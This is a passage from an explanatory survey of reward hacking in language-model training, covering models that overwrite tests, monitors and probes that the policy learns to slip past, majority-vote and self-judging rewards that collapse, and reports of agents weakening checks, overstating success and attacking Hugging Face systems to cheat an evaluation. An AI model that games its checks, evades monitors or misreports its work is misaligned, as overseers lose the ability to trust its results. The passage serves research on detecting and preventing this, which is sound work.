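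A hack needed no solution and earned a reward of 3.5 nearly every time. On an easier set of problems, where the model initially solved 49%, the same calculation gives an average reward of about 2.0 for honest attempts. The hack still earned more, but by a smaller margin, and training also had correct solutions to reinforce. The model hacked in 60% of unmonitored runs on the easier set, compared with 100% on the hard set, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

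*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on LeetCode problems, many of them with the same loophole. Under its stricter definition, even a correct solution counts as a hack if it comes with tests that are weaker than the real ones. Models that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the point where half their responses were hacks any sooner. Sampling more responses per problem did make models reach that point sooner, presumably because a rare hack was more likely to appear, and so did starting with the easy problems. This is consistent with the benefit of an easier set, because an easy-first order leaves the hard problems for the end, when there are few correct solutions to compete with a hack.

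Deng and colleagues also fitted a small simulator to ten runs of a smaller model and used it to choose the order of the problems. The orders they chose delayed the takeover by 97% on average compared with four ordinary orders. This leaves more time for useful training but doesn't close the loophole.

### What monitors changed

Developers can close the loophole by putting the real tests where the model's code cannot replace them. Without the loophole, the same training improved the model's programming and produced almost no hacking. But developers cannot close a loophole they have not noticed, so Wong and colleagues also tried monitors that flag suspicious responses. The training program then either subtracts points from a flagged response or leaves it out of the update.

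In the December 2025 experiments, which used three runs per method, penalties based on a probe, a small classifier that monitors the model's internal activity, prevented hacking in all three runs. The 2026 experiments used ten runs per method and trained for twice as long, and most runs with a simple probe or a language-model judge still ended in hacking. The probes' training data also helps explain the difference. The researchers had trained the earlier probe on examples of this kind of hack, whereas the simple probe in 2026 had seen only other kinds of data. When they gave a probe examples from three hacked runs and repeated those runs, the model did not hack in any of them, so this approach is useful to someone who already knows what the hack looks like.

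Wong and colleagues then compared the real monitors with artificial ones that gave the correct label except for random errors. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. The policy can learn the pattern in a real monitor's errors, which random errors lack.

The rewards show how accurate a monitor of the random kind has to be. A flag costs 3 points. By the time hacking starts to spread, the model solves about 35% of the problems. With a 90% accurate monitor, the average rewards are

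hack: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work scores higher than hacking only when the monitor's accuracy is above about 82%. At 70% accuracy, a hack scores 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65, because the monitor misses more hacks and also punishes more honest work. A real monitor can start above that threshold and fall below it as the policy learns which responses it misses.

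Four judges performed about equally on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Hacks that got past the main judge were more likely to come with explanations and reassuring messages. In three runs, the main judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in the training, fell by 30 to 34% on the same responses. The four judges shared a weakness, so a vote among them would have helped little.

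Heavier penalties suppressed more hacking, but in one set-up with double penalties that rose with the monitor's score, 40% of the runs degenerated. In those runs, the model learned to give only wrong answers that the monitor did not flag. Wong and colleagues report that no method fully prevented hacking without harming performance.

A different approach, inoculation prompting, gives the model permission to use the loophole during training and withdraws that permission afterwards, in the hope that the model will link the behaviour to the permission. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a second environment in which a model can alter its own checker. Two Qwen models that learned of the loophole from the prompt exploited it almost 100% of the time during training, and hardly ever once the prompt no longer mentioned it. In the December 2025 LeetCode experiments, inoculation gave only modest protection,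 and results varied widely between runs. Even where inoculation works, the reward during training still comes from the broken test, so it limits the spread of the behaviour but doesn't make the grade more informative.

### Honest tests that repeat the same mistake

A model can also write misleading tests without exploiting anything. Suppose a model has to count the prices that are at most 9 in the list 4, 9 and 12. The right answer is 2. If the model takes "at most 9" to mean "below 9", its code will return 1. If it also writes the test, the test will check for 1, and the code will pass.

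Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, planted this misreading in a small model. The model then wrote its own exercises and programs, a computer ran the programs to produce the answer key, and the model trained on its solutions that matched the key. In all 1,302 exercises of this type that the researchers checked, the key contained the misreading. After three rounds of training, the model gave the right answer at most 3% of the time on questions that exposed the error. When a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the program for the key, the figure rose to between 23% and 58%.

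Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the failure was close to inevitable, because they had trained the model to write programs with this error. A more informative contrast comes from the model's natural false belief about how Python rounds numbers, which led it to give the corresponding wrong answer 61% of the time. Training on answer keys from executed code reduced this to 4%. Running a program is an excellent outside check on what the program does, but it cannot show whether that is what the exercise asked for.

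A correct answer key was not always enough either. The training used only exercises that the model solved between one and seven times out of eight. The researchers had also planted a second misreading, about how to count positions in a list, and the model applied it so consistently that it almost never produced the right answer. Those exercises therefore dropped out of the training, and after six rounds in one run the misreading had barely weakened. The training did correct the misreading of "at most", but the model increasingly counted the next price above the limit when no price was equal to it, an error it had rarely made before.

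Ordinary code shows a similar pattern without planted errors. According to figures given by Chauhan and colleagues, Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests written by language models after faulty code caught 14% of faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), tests found 13.5% of bugs when the prompt contained correct code and 7.1% when it contained incorrect code. Its results also suggest that models are misled less by their own code than by code from other sources, so the main problem may be seeing a faulty solution, whoever wrote it.

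Hiding the code from the test writer reduces this copying, but the tests then miss bugs that are specific to the code. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes this dilemma for a single model that learns to write both code and tests. If the model can see its own code while it writes the tests, it can earn an easy reward by writing trivial ones. The paper instead trains two models with opposed rewards, one for writing code that passes the tests and the other for writing tests that the code fails. The resulting code-writing models matched or outperformed models trained on human-written tests. The set-up still relies on an outside check, because the training program runs every test against a reference solution and corrects any wrong expected answer.

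### How common interference is in current agents

The experiments above use small models, mostly in environments that researchers built to have a weakness. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by MIRI, collects results from evaluators and developers on widely used systems. The rates vary greatly with the setting. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one programming benchmark. The research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found both often, but fewer than 2% of sessions contained a severe case. METR's figure comes from one model on one set of difficult tasks, so it would be a poor estimate for everyday use.

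Models have interfered with more than the tests themselves. Rogero describes agents that found stored answers, and a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. Such behaviour also makes evaluation scores less reliable. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, and METR did not treat the resulting scores as a robust measure of what the model could do.

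Asking a model not to cheat has had limited effect. In METR's 2025 tests of an earlier model on one task, the cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models do this more often. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, each with one model family as an exception, and a third in which they did it less. A more capable model can find more loopholes but needs them less often. Task difficulty may matter more than capability. On one benchmark in the survey, models that did not hack the standard tasks sometimes did so on harder versions, and Qwen3-4B similarly hacked more often when it could solve fewer of its exercises.

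## Rewards taken from the model's own confidence or majority answer

A model that writes its own grade can give any answer full marks. Intrinsic rewards prevent this because the training program calculates the reward from the model's answers or the probabilities it assigned while generating them. But the reward still depends entirely on what the model produces, so the model can raise it by answering more consistently or confidently, whether or not it is right.

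### How the rewards work

The best-known method is majority-vote training, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025). The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. For each question, the training program

1. samples many responses from the model (64 in the main experiments),
2. extracts the final answer from each response,
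3. treats the most common answer as correct, and
4. rewards the responses that gave it.

The reward for a response y is

r(y) = 1 if the final answer of y is the most common one, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gives 72 four times, 68 three times, 70 twice and 27 once. The four responses that gave 72 get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. "Majority" here means the most common answer, even if it has less than half the votes.

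Other methods skip the vote and reward low uncertainty directly. A simple version uses the average log-probability of the response:

r(y) = (1/n) · Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response, and π(yₜ | …) is the probability that the model gave to token t after the question and the preceding tokens. A response scores −0.11 if every token had probability 0.9, and −0.69 if every token had probability 0.5. Training therefore favours responses that the model was already likely to write.

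Both kinds of reward rely on frequent or confident answers being more likely to be correct, which they often are. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a vote among 64 responses from one maths model was right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for a vote between two.

The rewards can also be mostly right when the vote is wrong. If the correct answer in the example is 75, which the model never gave, the four responses that said 72 are wrongly rewarded, but the other six correctly get zero. Fewer rewards are right as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. If all ten responses had said 72, all ten rewards would have been wrong.

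### Why the most common answer takes over

He and colleagues work out how majority-vote training changes a model's answers to a single question. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer. They start from a standard training objective, maximising the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the current policy. For a fixed reward, the best policy multiplies the current probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is that response's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

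Responses with the majority answer have a reward of 1, so their total probability p becomes p·e^(1/β) before rescaling. The other responses have a reward of 0, and their total stays at 1 − p. The new majority share is therefore

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If p is 0.4 and β is 1, this gives 1.087 / (1.087 + 0.6), or 0.64. Repeating the calculation gives 0.83 and then 0.93. Each step multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by 2.72.

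Real training is slower because each step in the formula reaches the best policy for a fixed reward, while an actual update goes only part of the way. When He and colleagues trained a model on one question with 1,024 responses per step, the majority share rose from 13% to 39% in ten steps and to 99.8% in fifty. Their main experiments also left out the penalty, so the formula explains the direction of training better than its speed.

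The formula contains only p and β, and correctness appears nowhere in it, so the reward is unfalsifiable for the training loop.

He and colleagues turn the calculation into a theorem with two assumptions. The most common answer must stay the same throughout training, and every update must cover at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the best policy. The majority share then converges to 1, and the combined share of all other answers eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor or faster at each step. That factor is e^(−1/β), or 0.37 when β is 1, only if every update reaches the best policy. The theorem covers majority voting on one question, and the paper only sketches a proof for most of the other intrinsic rewards.

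The assumption of a stable majority is safest when the program samples many responses. With only eight, an answer that the model gives 30% of the time will sometimes outvote one that it gives 40% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this sampling error from the case where the model's most likely answer is wrong. More samples reduce sampling error, but they make the vote wrong more often in the second case. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, a vote among three responses is right 35% of the time, compared with 25% for 11 responses and only about 2% for 101. They conclude that a wrong but decisive majority generally cannot be identified without outside supervision, because it looks just as reliable as a correct one.

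### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems. They rewarded one version for matching the majority vote among its own answers and another for matching the true answers. On three sets of competition problems, the majority-vote version at first did as well as the other, and sometimes better. With further training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

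They then tried to prevent the collapse by tuning four training settings for each of five intrinsic rewards. When the program split each batch of responses into many tiny updates, so that most updates relied on votes from an outdated policy, the model collapsed within 20 steps. Sampling 32 responses per question led to collapse within 180 steps, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. With a larger sample, the vote reflects the model's preference more reliably, so training strengthens that preference faster.

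Nearly all settings eventually failed. Even when He and colleagues combined the most stable ones, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They call collapse inevitable, which slightly overstates their evidence. Self-Certainty, a reward that measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, stayed stable in several settings for as long as the runs lasted, although it improved the model very little.

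The rewards failed in different ways:

- Majority voting and Self-Certainty degraded gradually.
- A reward equal to the probability of the whole response led to very short answers. This follows from multiplying the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003.
- Rewards that average certainty over the response led to repetition. A response of 10 tokens with probabilities of 0.6 has an average log-probability of −0.51. Adding 90 repeated tokens with probabilities of 0.99 raises the average to −0.06.

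In the last two cases, the model raised its certainty in ways that had little to do with the question. Dividing by length prevents the first method but encourages the second.

To see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using the average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

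Training on one problem can still help with another. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was usually wrong and trained a separate copy of the model on each. All six copies learned to solve two other problems that the original model had got wrong. However, those were the two problems whose answers had changed from wrong to right in the earlier experiment, so they were unusually easy to correct. The result doesn't show how common such transfer is.

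### Small training sets and an early warning

He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Three repetitions with different random subsets gave the same results for 32 and 512 problems.

When the model was trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, it became confident in those answers, but its accuracy on two sets of competition problems still improved. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few answers through small, local changes, whereas a large set changes its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that training on 512 problems moved the model's output probabilities about twice as far from the original model's as training on 32 did.

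Some models collapse even when trained on a small set of problems. Wang and colleagues applied majority-vote training to AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, and two of their five models collapsed. Those two had solved fewer than 1% of the problems before training, so their votes contained almost no useful information.

He and colleagues also measure when the collapse happens, defining the Model Collapse Step as the step at which the share of correct rewards falls below 1%. Across seven models, a later collapse correlated with a larger gain from ordinary training on true answers. The seven short runs used less than a fifth of the tokens full training would have needed, so the indicator could help developers choose a model before starting a long run.

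Measuring the indicator requires true answers, because the program can check whether a reward is correct only by comparing it with the true answer. The paper describes the indicator as needing no true answers, but that holds only for the training. A developer without an answer key would need a substitute, such as a sudden rise in agreement.

### The contrast with outside computation

He and colleagues argue that rewards computed outside the model have a better chance of working at scale. Compilers and formal proof checkers don't become less reliable as the model changes, but a majority vote does, because it comes from the policy being trained. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a popular wrong answer gains votes in every round of ordinary majority-vote training, but verification with a tool can correct it.

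He and colleagues support their argument with an experiment whose reward is less external than the argument calls for. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A calculator could have checked each solution, but the model checked its own by following a separate prompt. This worked much better than rewarding certainty. The share of correct rewards fell at around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the checker, and then recovered to above one half.

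The base model succeeded with one wording of the checking prompt and failed with another. A version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both and improved from about 60% to over 80%. The experiment supports the idea that checking a sum is easier than finding one. It doesn't show what happens when the check is independent of the model, because the model still produced the verdict.

### Why more training problems can cause collapse

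The theorem for a single question predicts that training moves each problem towards the model's most likely answer to it, however many other problems there are. This does not explain why 512 problems should be more dangerous than 32, or why a collapsed model may give the same answer to every problem. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the problems influence each other through shared parameters.

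Ding starts with a question that has two possible answers, plus and minus. The model gives plus with probability p, and the program samples three responses and rewards the majority. In this simple version of training, the groups that split two to one cancel out on average, which leaves the unanimous groups. Three pluses occur with probability p³ and push the model towards plus by 1 − p. Three minuses occur with probability (1 − p)³ and push it towards minus by p. The average push, or drift, is

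F = p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)³p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The drift is zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it, so the model moves towards whichever answer is already more likely. The drift is strongest at p = 0.79, where F is 0.096. It weakens beyond that point because p has little room left to rise.

Now take N such questions, half leaning towards plus and half towards minus. Ding writes the model's preference on question i as

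zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The preference z is the logarithm of the odds, so z = 0.5 means a probability of 62%. The parameter uᵢ affects only question i, while v shifts every question in the same direction, as a general bias toward one answer or format might. λ sets the strength of this shift. One pass through 1,000 questions updates each uᵢ once and the shared parameter v 1,000 times.

At first the pushes on v cancel because half the questions favour each answer, but this balance is unstable. Suppose all the questions start with a confidence of 0.5 in their preferred answer, and random sampling shifts every z by 0.1 towards plus. The questions that lean towards plus now have a confidence of 0.6 and a drift of 0.067, while those that lean towards minus have a confidence of 0.4 and a drift of 0.047 in the other direction. The net push moves v further towards plus, and the imbalance grows.

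This continues only while the model is undecided. Once its confidence on most questions passes 79%, a further shift towards plus weakens the push from the plus side, and the imbalance shrinks. The outcome depends on whether the model settles on a separate answer to each question before the shared shift becomes large enough to flip half of them. With more questions, each gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to settle, so the shared shift has more time to grow.

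Ding's estimate of the critical number of problems is

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

Here δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, a is the starting confidence, F(a) is the drift at that confidence and F* is the maximum drift of 0.096. With λ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a = 0.5, F(a) is 0.058 and the logarithm in the denominator is 0.514. The estimate is then

4.61 / (0.01 × 0.514) ≈ 900

Halving λ raises it to about 3,600. Raising the starting confidence from 0.5 to 1 (a probability of 73%) raises it to about 8,000. If the model starts above 79% on every question, the theory predicts no collapse, however many problems there are.

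The formula gets the threshold's order of magnitude right in Ding's own simulations, but not its exact value. With λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 0.5, half the simulated runs collapsed at about 536 problems. The simulations draw the initial imbalance at random instead of fixing it at 0.01, and the formula leaves out a constant. The simulations did confirm that the threshold falls roughly with the square of λ.

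### What the small-network test confirmed

Ding then tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. Ding trained the network briefly with correct labels, then switched to majority votes.

One version of the network had no shared direction. It processed each input twice, once with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one result from the other, so anything that pushed all answers the same way cancelled out. This version never collapsed in 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared parameter back, it collapsed in 335 of 336 runs. Removing and then restoring the suspected cause gives much better evidence than a correlation between collapse and the number of problems.

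An ordinary version of the network behaved more like the language models in the experiments by He and colleagues. In one setting, it collapsed in none of the six runs with 16 problems and in all six runs with 512 or more. Making its initial answers less certain also increased the number of collapses.

The theory was much less successful at predicting individual cases. Ding measured the shared influences in each network before training and used them to simulate what would happen. In 71% of the test conditions, the simulation correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The simulation ranked runs by risk fairly well, but its worst errors underestimated the risk. In one network where the theory predicted almost no growth of the shared shift, 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

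One reason is that the theory treats the influences between problems as fixed, but they change during training. A real network also has more than one shared direction. Ding added a bonus for keeping plus and minus answers balanced overall, and the network stopped giving the same answer to everything. Its accuracy still fell to chance, because it learned another arbitrary rule that produced balanced answers.

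Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the account is only a plausible explanation of the threshold that He and colleagues found between 128 and 512 problems. Nobody has yet measured the shared direction in such a model and used it to predict the threshold.

### Breaking the loop with a second model

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied which reward errors do the most damage. A majority vote can reward a wrong answer or fail to reward a correct one. They trained a small model on arithmetic, using majority votes to set the rewards, and corrected some of those rewards using the true answers.

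| Rewards repaired | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| All correct answers that had earned nothing | 74.8% |
| 30% of the wrong answers that had earned a reward | 75.4% |
| All wrong answers that had earned a reward | 96.0% |

Removing less than a third of the undeserved rewards helped as much as restoring every missing reward. This comparison is not entirely fair, since most of the errors were undeserved rewards. But when Tan and colleagues held the total amount of error constant in a separate experiment, undeserved rewards were still more harmful than missing ones.

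Their remedy, called RLER, trains two or more copies of the model and pools their answers. Each copy trains on different questions, so the copies drift apart and are less likely to share every mistake. The method also makes the reward less absolute. If α is the confidence of the combined vote, the reward for an answer is

r = α · (1 if it is the most common answer, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) · (its share of the votes)

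Suppose α is 0.6, the leading answer has 10 of 16 votes and another answer has 4. The leading answer earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.625, or 0.85, and the other earns 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.10. Under simple majority voting, the leading answer would earn 1 and the other 0. RLER also drops some of the leading answers from the update when the vote is uncertain. At the end, it merges the copies into one model.

Tan and colleagues compared RLER with other methods on six sets of competition problems and on arithmetic exercises they generated themselves, so that the model could not have seen them before. The table gives the average accuracy of a single attempt and, in the other columns, the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts.

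| Training | Competition maths, single attempt | At least 1 of 8 | Arithmetic, single attempt | At least 1 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 54.8% | 41.5% | 89.2% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| Best other method without labels | 35.3% | 51.2% | 60.4% | 61.5% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% | 71.5% | 75.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% | 93.2% | 95.5% |

In the competition results, RLER scored 2.2 percentage points above its best rival and 1.4 points below training on true answers, which the paper reports as relative differences of 6.2% and 3.6%. On arithmetic, RLER beat its best rival by 11 points but remained almost 22 points below training on true answers.

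Majority-vote training made a typical attempt more accurate, but the share of arithmetic exercises the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89% to 60%. Sharpening would produce this result, because the model becomes more reliable where its most common answer is right and stops finding the right answer elsewhere. The drop was smaller with RLER, while training on true answers improved both measures.

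The copies in RLER also start from the same model, so they share its initial misconceptions, which a vote among them cannot correct. In the competition experiment, their combined vote was only two to five percentage points more accurate than the average copy once training was under way.

Other methods address weak majorities. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when the vote is divided. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when it meets a strict standard of agreement, and adds negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. These methods help when the vote is close, but a wrong answer that the model gives consistently still passes a test for strong agreement more easily than a correct answer it gives less often.

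### What the method's defenders can claim

The gains from majority-vote training are often large. Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 competition from 12.9% to 40.2%, and its average over four benchmarks from 31% to 55%. Training on one benchmark also improved its results on others. The method raised the AIME 2024 accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning, from 51.7% to 69.2%.

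Training can also make a model more accurate than its own initial majority vote. On one set of competition problems, He and colleagues found that a majority vote among 1,024 responses from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 51% of the time, while a single response from the trained model was right 68% of the time. If training had only made the model repeat its original favourites, it could not have passed 51%. The theorem for a single question does not rule this out, because it applies only when the favourite never changes. With many questions, what the model learns from one can change its favourite on another, and the program takes a new vote in every round.

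Some models improve on familiar benchmarks even with random rewards, perhaps because they saw the problems in earlier training, so improvement on those benchmarks doesn't show that majority votes are informative. Tan and colleagues therefore tested the votes on their newly generated arithmetic exercises. Majority votes raised the model's accuracy by 16 points and random rewards did not improve it, so the votes carried information about which answers were correct.

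Majority-vote training can also help without choosing the best moment to stop. Wang and colleagues fixed the training length in advance and reported only the final result, since a user without an answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked. Across five small models and six benchmarks, majority-vote training beat the original model in 23 of 30 cases, did worse in four, and collapsed in three. Some losses were severe, including a fall from 39.5% to 10.9%. Testing on a small set of problems with known answers, kept out of the training, would have revealed that fall in time to stop.

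## Judges that see the answer before forming their own

A majority vote rewards the most common answer without examining it. In self-rewarding training, the model reads and judges each of its answers, so it could catch a mistake that most of them share. Whether it does depends partly on whether it works out its own answer before evaluating the one it is given.

### The self-rewarding recipe

The recipe comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. Each later round had four steps:

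1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model being trained samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5 for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the program averages the scores.
4. The program pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and trains the model to prefer the first. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

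On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the model's win rate rose from 9.9% before self-rewarding training to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second. The model also became better at judging, which was the main reason for using one model in both roles. A separate reward model normally stays fixed during training, so its quality limits what the model being trained can learn.

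The win rates measure GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 had no answer key either. Yuan and colleagues also found no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes earlier self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics. Its method has the model judge individual steps instead.

### Where self-judging has worked

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (later retitled *RLSR*), got better results by choosing problems that are easier to check than to solve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the previous section, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge saw only the final answer, so the model being trained could not add persuasive commentary. With the most explicit of four judging prompts, the model improved by about 20%, about as much as when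 a program checked the answers. With each of the other three prompts, it learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted.

The same model also wrote practice integrals, solved them and trained on verdicts from a frozen copy of itself. It reached 43% on the qualifying exam for the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a gain of 8% over the original model. GPT-4o scored 42%, which is about the same on an exam of only 20 problems. On a simpler set of integrals, the judge wrongly accepted about 10% of answers and wrongly rejected about 10%, and the model still improved. This fits the earlier analysis of noise, in which a judge with modest, fairly stable error rates slows learning but doesn't reverse it.

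A judge does not always have to be better at the task than the policy. When GPT-4o judged a model that already beat it on the exam, that model's score rose from 50% to 67%. Checking an integral by differentiating it, for example, is usually much easier than finding it.

Simonds and colleagues suggest that self-judged training levelled off because the judge was frozen, and that updating it might help. But an updated judge can get worse. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to give safe answers and deliberately altered some of its self-grades. When about 85% of the initial grades matched those of an outside grader, GPT-5, three rounds of training improved the answers. When only 72% matched, quality fell by 13.3 points. After the first update, it fell by 12.8 points if the judge changed with the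 policy, but by only 0.1 if the judge stayed frozen. The level of agreement needed for improvement varied with the model and the task.

### Higher acceptance without higher accuracy

Zhou tested self-judging on GSM8K, a collection of primary-school maths problems. Qwen3-4B answered in a short fixed format with its reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy low. The same model then judged each answer without an answer key. In each of two rounds, the program sampled four answers to each of 128 questions, paired accepted answers with rejected ones, and trained the model on the pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO). Zhou measured the results on 1,319 separate problems, using the hidden answer key.

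Let A be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate and FNR the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts A·(1 − FNR) + (1 − A)·FPR of all answers, and subtracting A gives the formula for the judge–truth gap from the first section:

gap = (1 − A)·FPR − A·FNR

Before training, A was 0.209, FPR 0.651 and FNR 0.036, so

gap = 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507

This matches the direct measurement, in which the judge accepted 71.6% of answers and 20.9% were correct, so even before training it accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. After training, averaged over three runs, it accepted 93.8% while accuracy was 20.2%, a gap of about 74 points. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy did not clearly change.

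The policy and the judge were the same model, so training might have made the judge more lenient. Zhou tested this by having the original, frozen judge score wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average after training, and they looked orderly but contained faulty arithmetic.

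In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. Rewarding the judge's approval instead raised acceptance by 14 points and left accuracy flat. The control links the inflation to the judge's reward rather than to DPO. However, even rewarding correct answers improved accuracy only slightly in such a short run, so the flat accuracy is weaker evidence against self-judging than the rise in acceptance.

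Wang found a similar pattern with a different training algorithm, frozen judges and policies that wrote out their reasoning. Acceptance on new problems rose in all 11 policy-judge pairs where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. Training on true answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points. It produced no clear gain for the smaller policy, so the judge can't be the only reason that policy didn't improve.

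The gap can never exceed 1 − A, the share of wrong answers, so the policy's error rate limits the possible damage. This bound follows from the definitions, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments show how close training comes to it.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 |
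| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, with written reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

The gap can be small even when the judge is unreliable. In the third setting, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but there were few of them. Suppressing the model's reasoning therefore made the headline result much larger than it would be if the same model reasoned normally. The risk remains on tasks that are hard for a model even when it reasons, and developers often lack an answer key for those tasks.

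Inflation appeared in three of five runs when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as both policy and judge. In those three, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points without a significant change in accuracy. In the other two, neither acceptance nor the false-positive rate rose. The inflated Gemma runs also produced longer answers, unlike the Qwen runs, so a rule based on length would not have caught the inflation in both models.

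### Why more judges did not help

A natural response to one judge's weakness is to ask several judges. Zhou showed the Qwen policy's answers to other models that had played no part in the training, and also formed a panel that accepted an answer only if all three members did. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each model and the panel accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
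|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of the first three, unanimous | 44% | 55% |

This was the run in which the panel did best. Its average over all three runs was 65% after training.

The policy had learned to convince only its own judge, but its wrong answers also convinced the others. After training, all three panel members accepted 255 wrong answers on questions where they had not all accepted the policy's earlier answer. On 117 of those questions, none of them had accepted it.

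Multiplying the members' acceptance rates shows how the panel would have done if their errors had been independent. Before training, it would have accepted

0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76 = 24%

of wrong answers instead of 44%, so shared errors nearly doubled its false-positive rate. After training, the same calculation gives 47%, not far below the actual 55%. By then each member accepted so many wrong answers that even independent errors would have left the panel unreliable.

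Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%. It also raised the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, from 56% to 85%. Adding judges cannot satisfy the earlier condition of more than 2q observers if one plausible mistake can mislead them all.

Judges share errors even when nobody trains a policy against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

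k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

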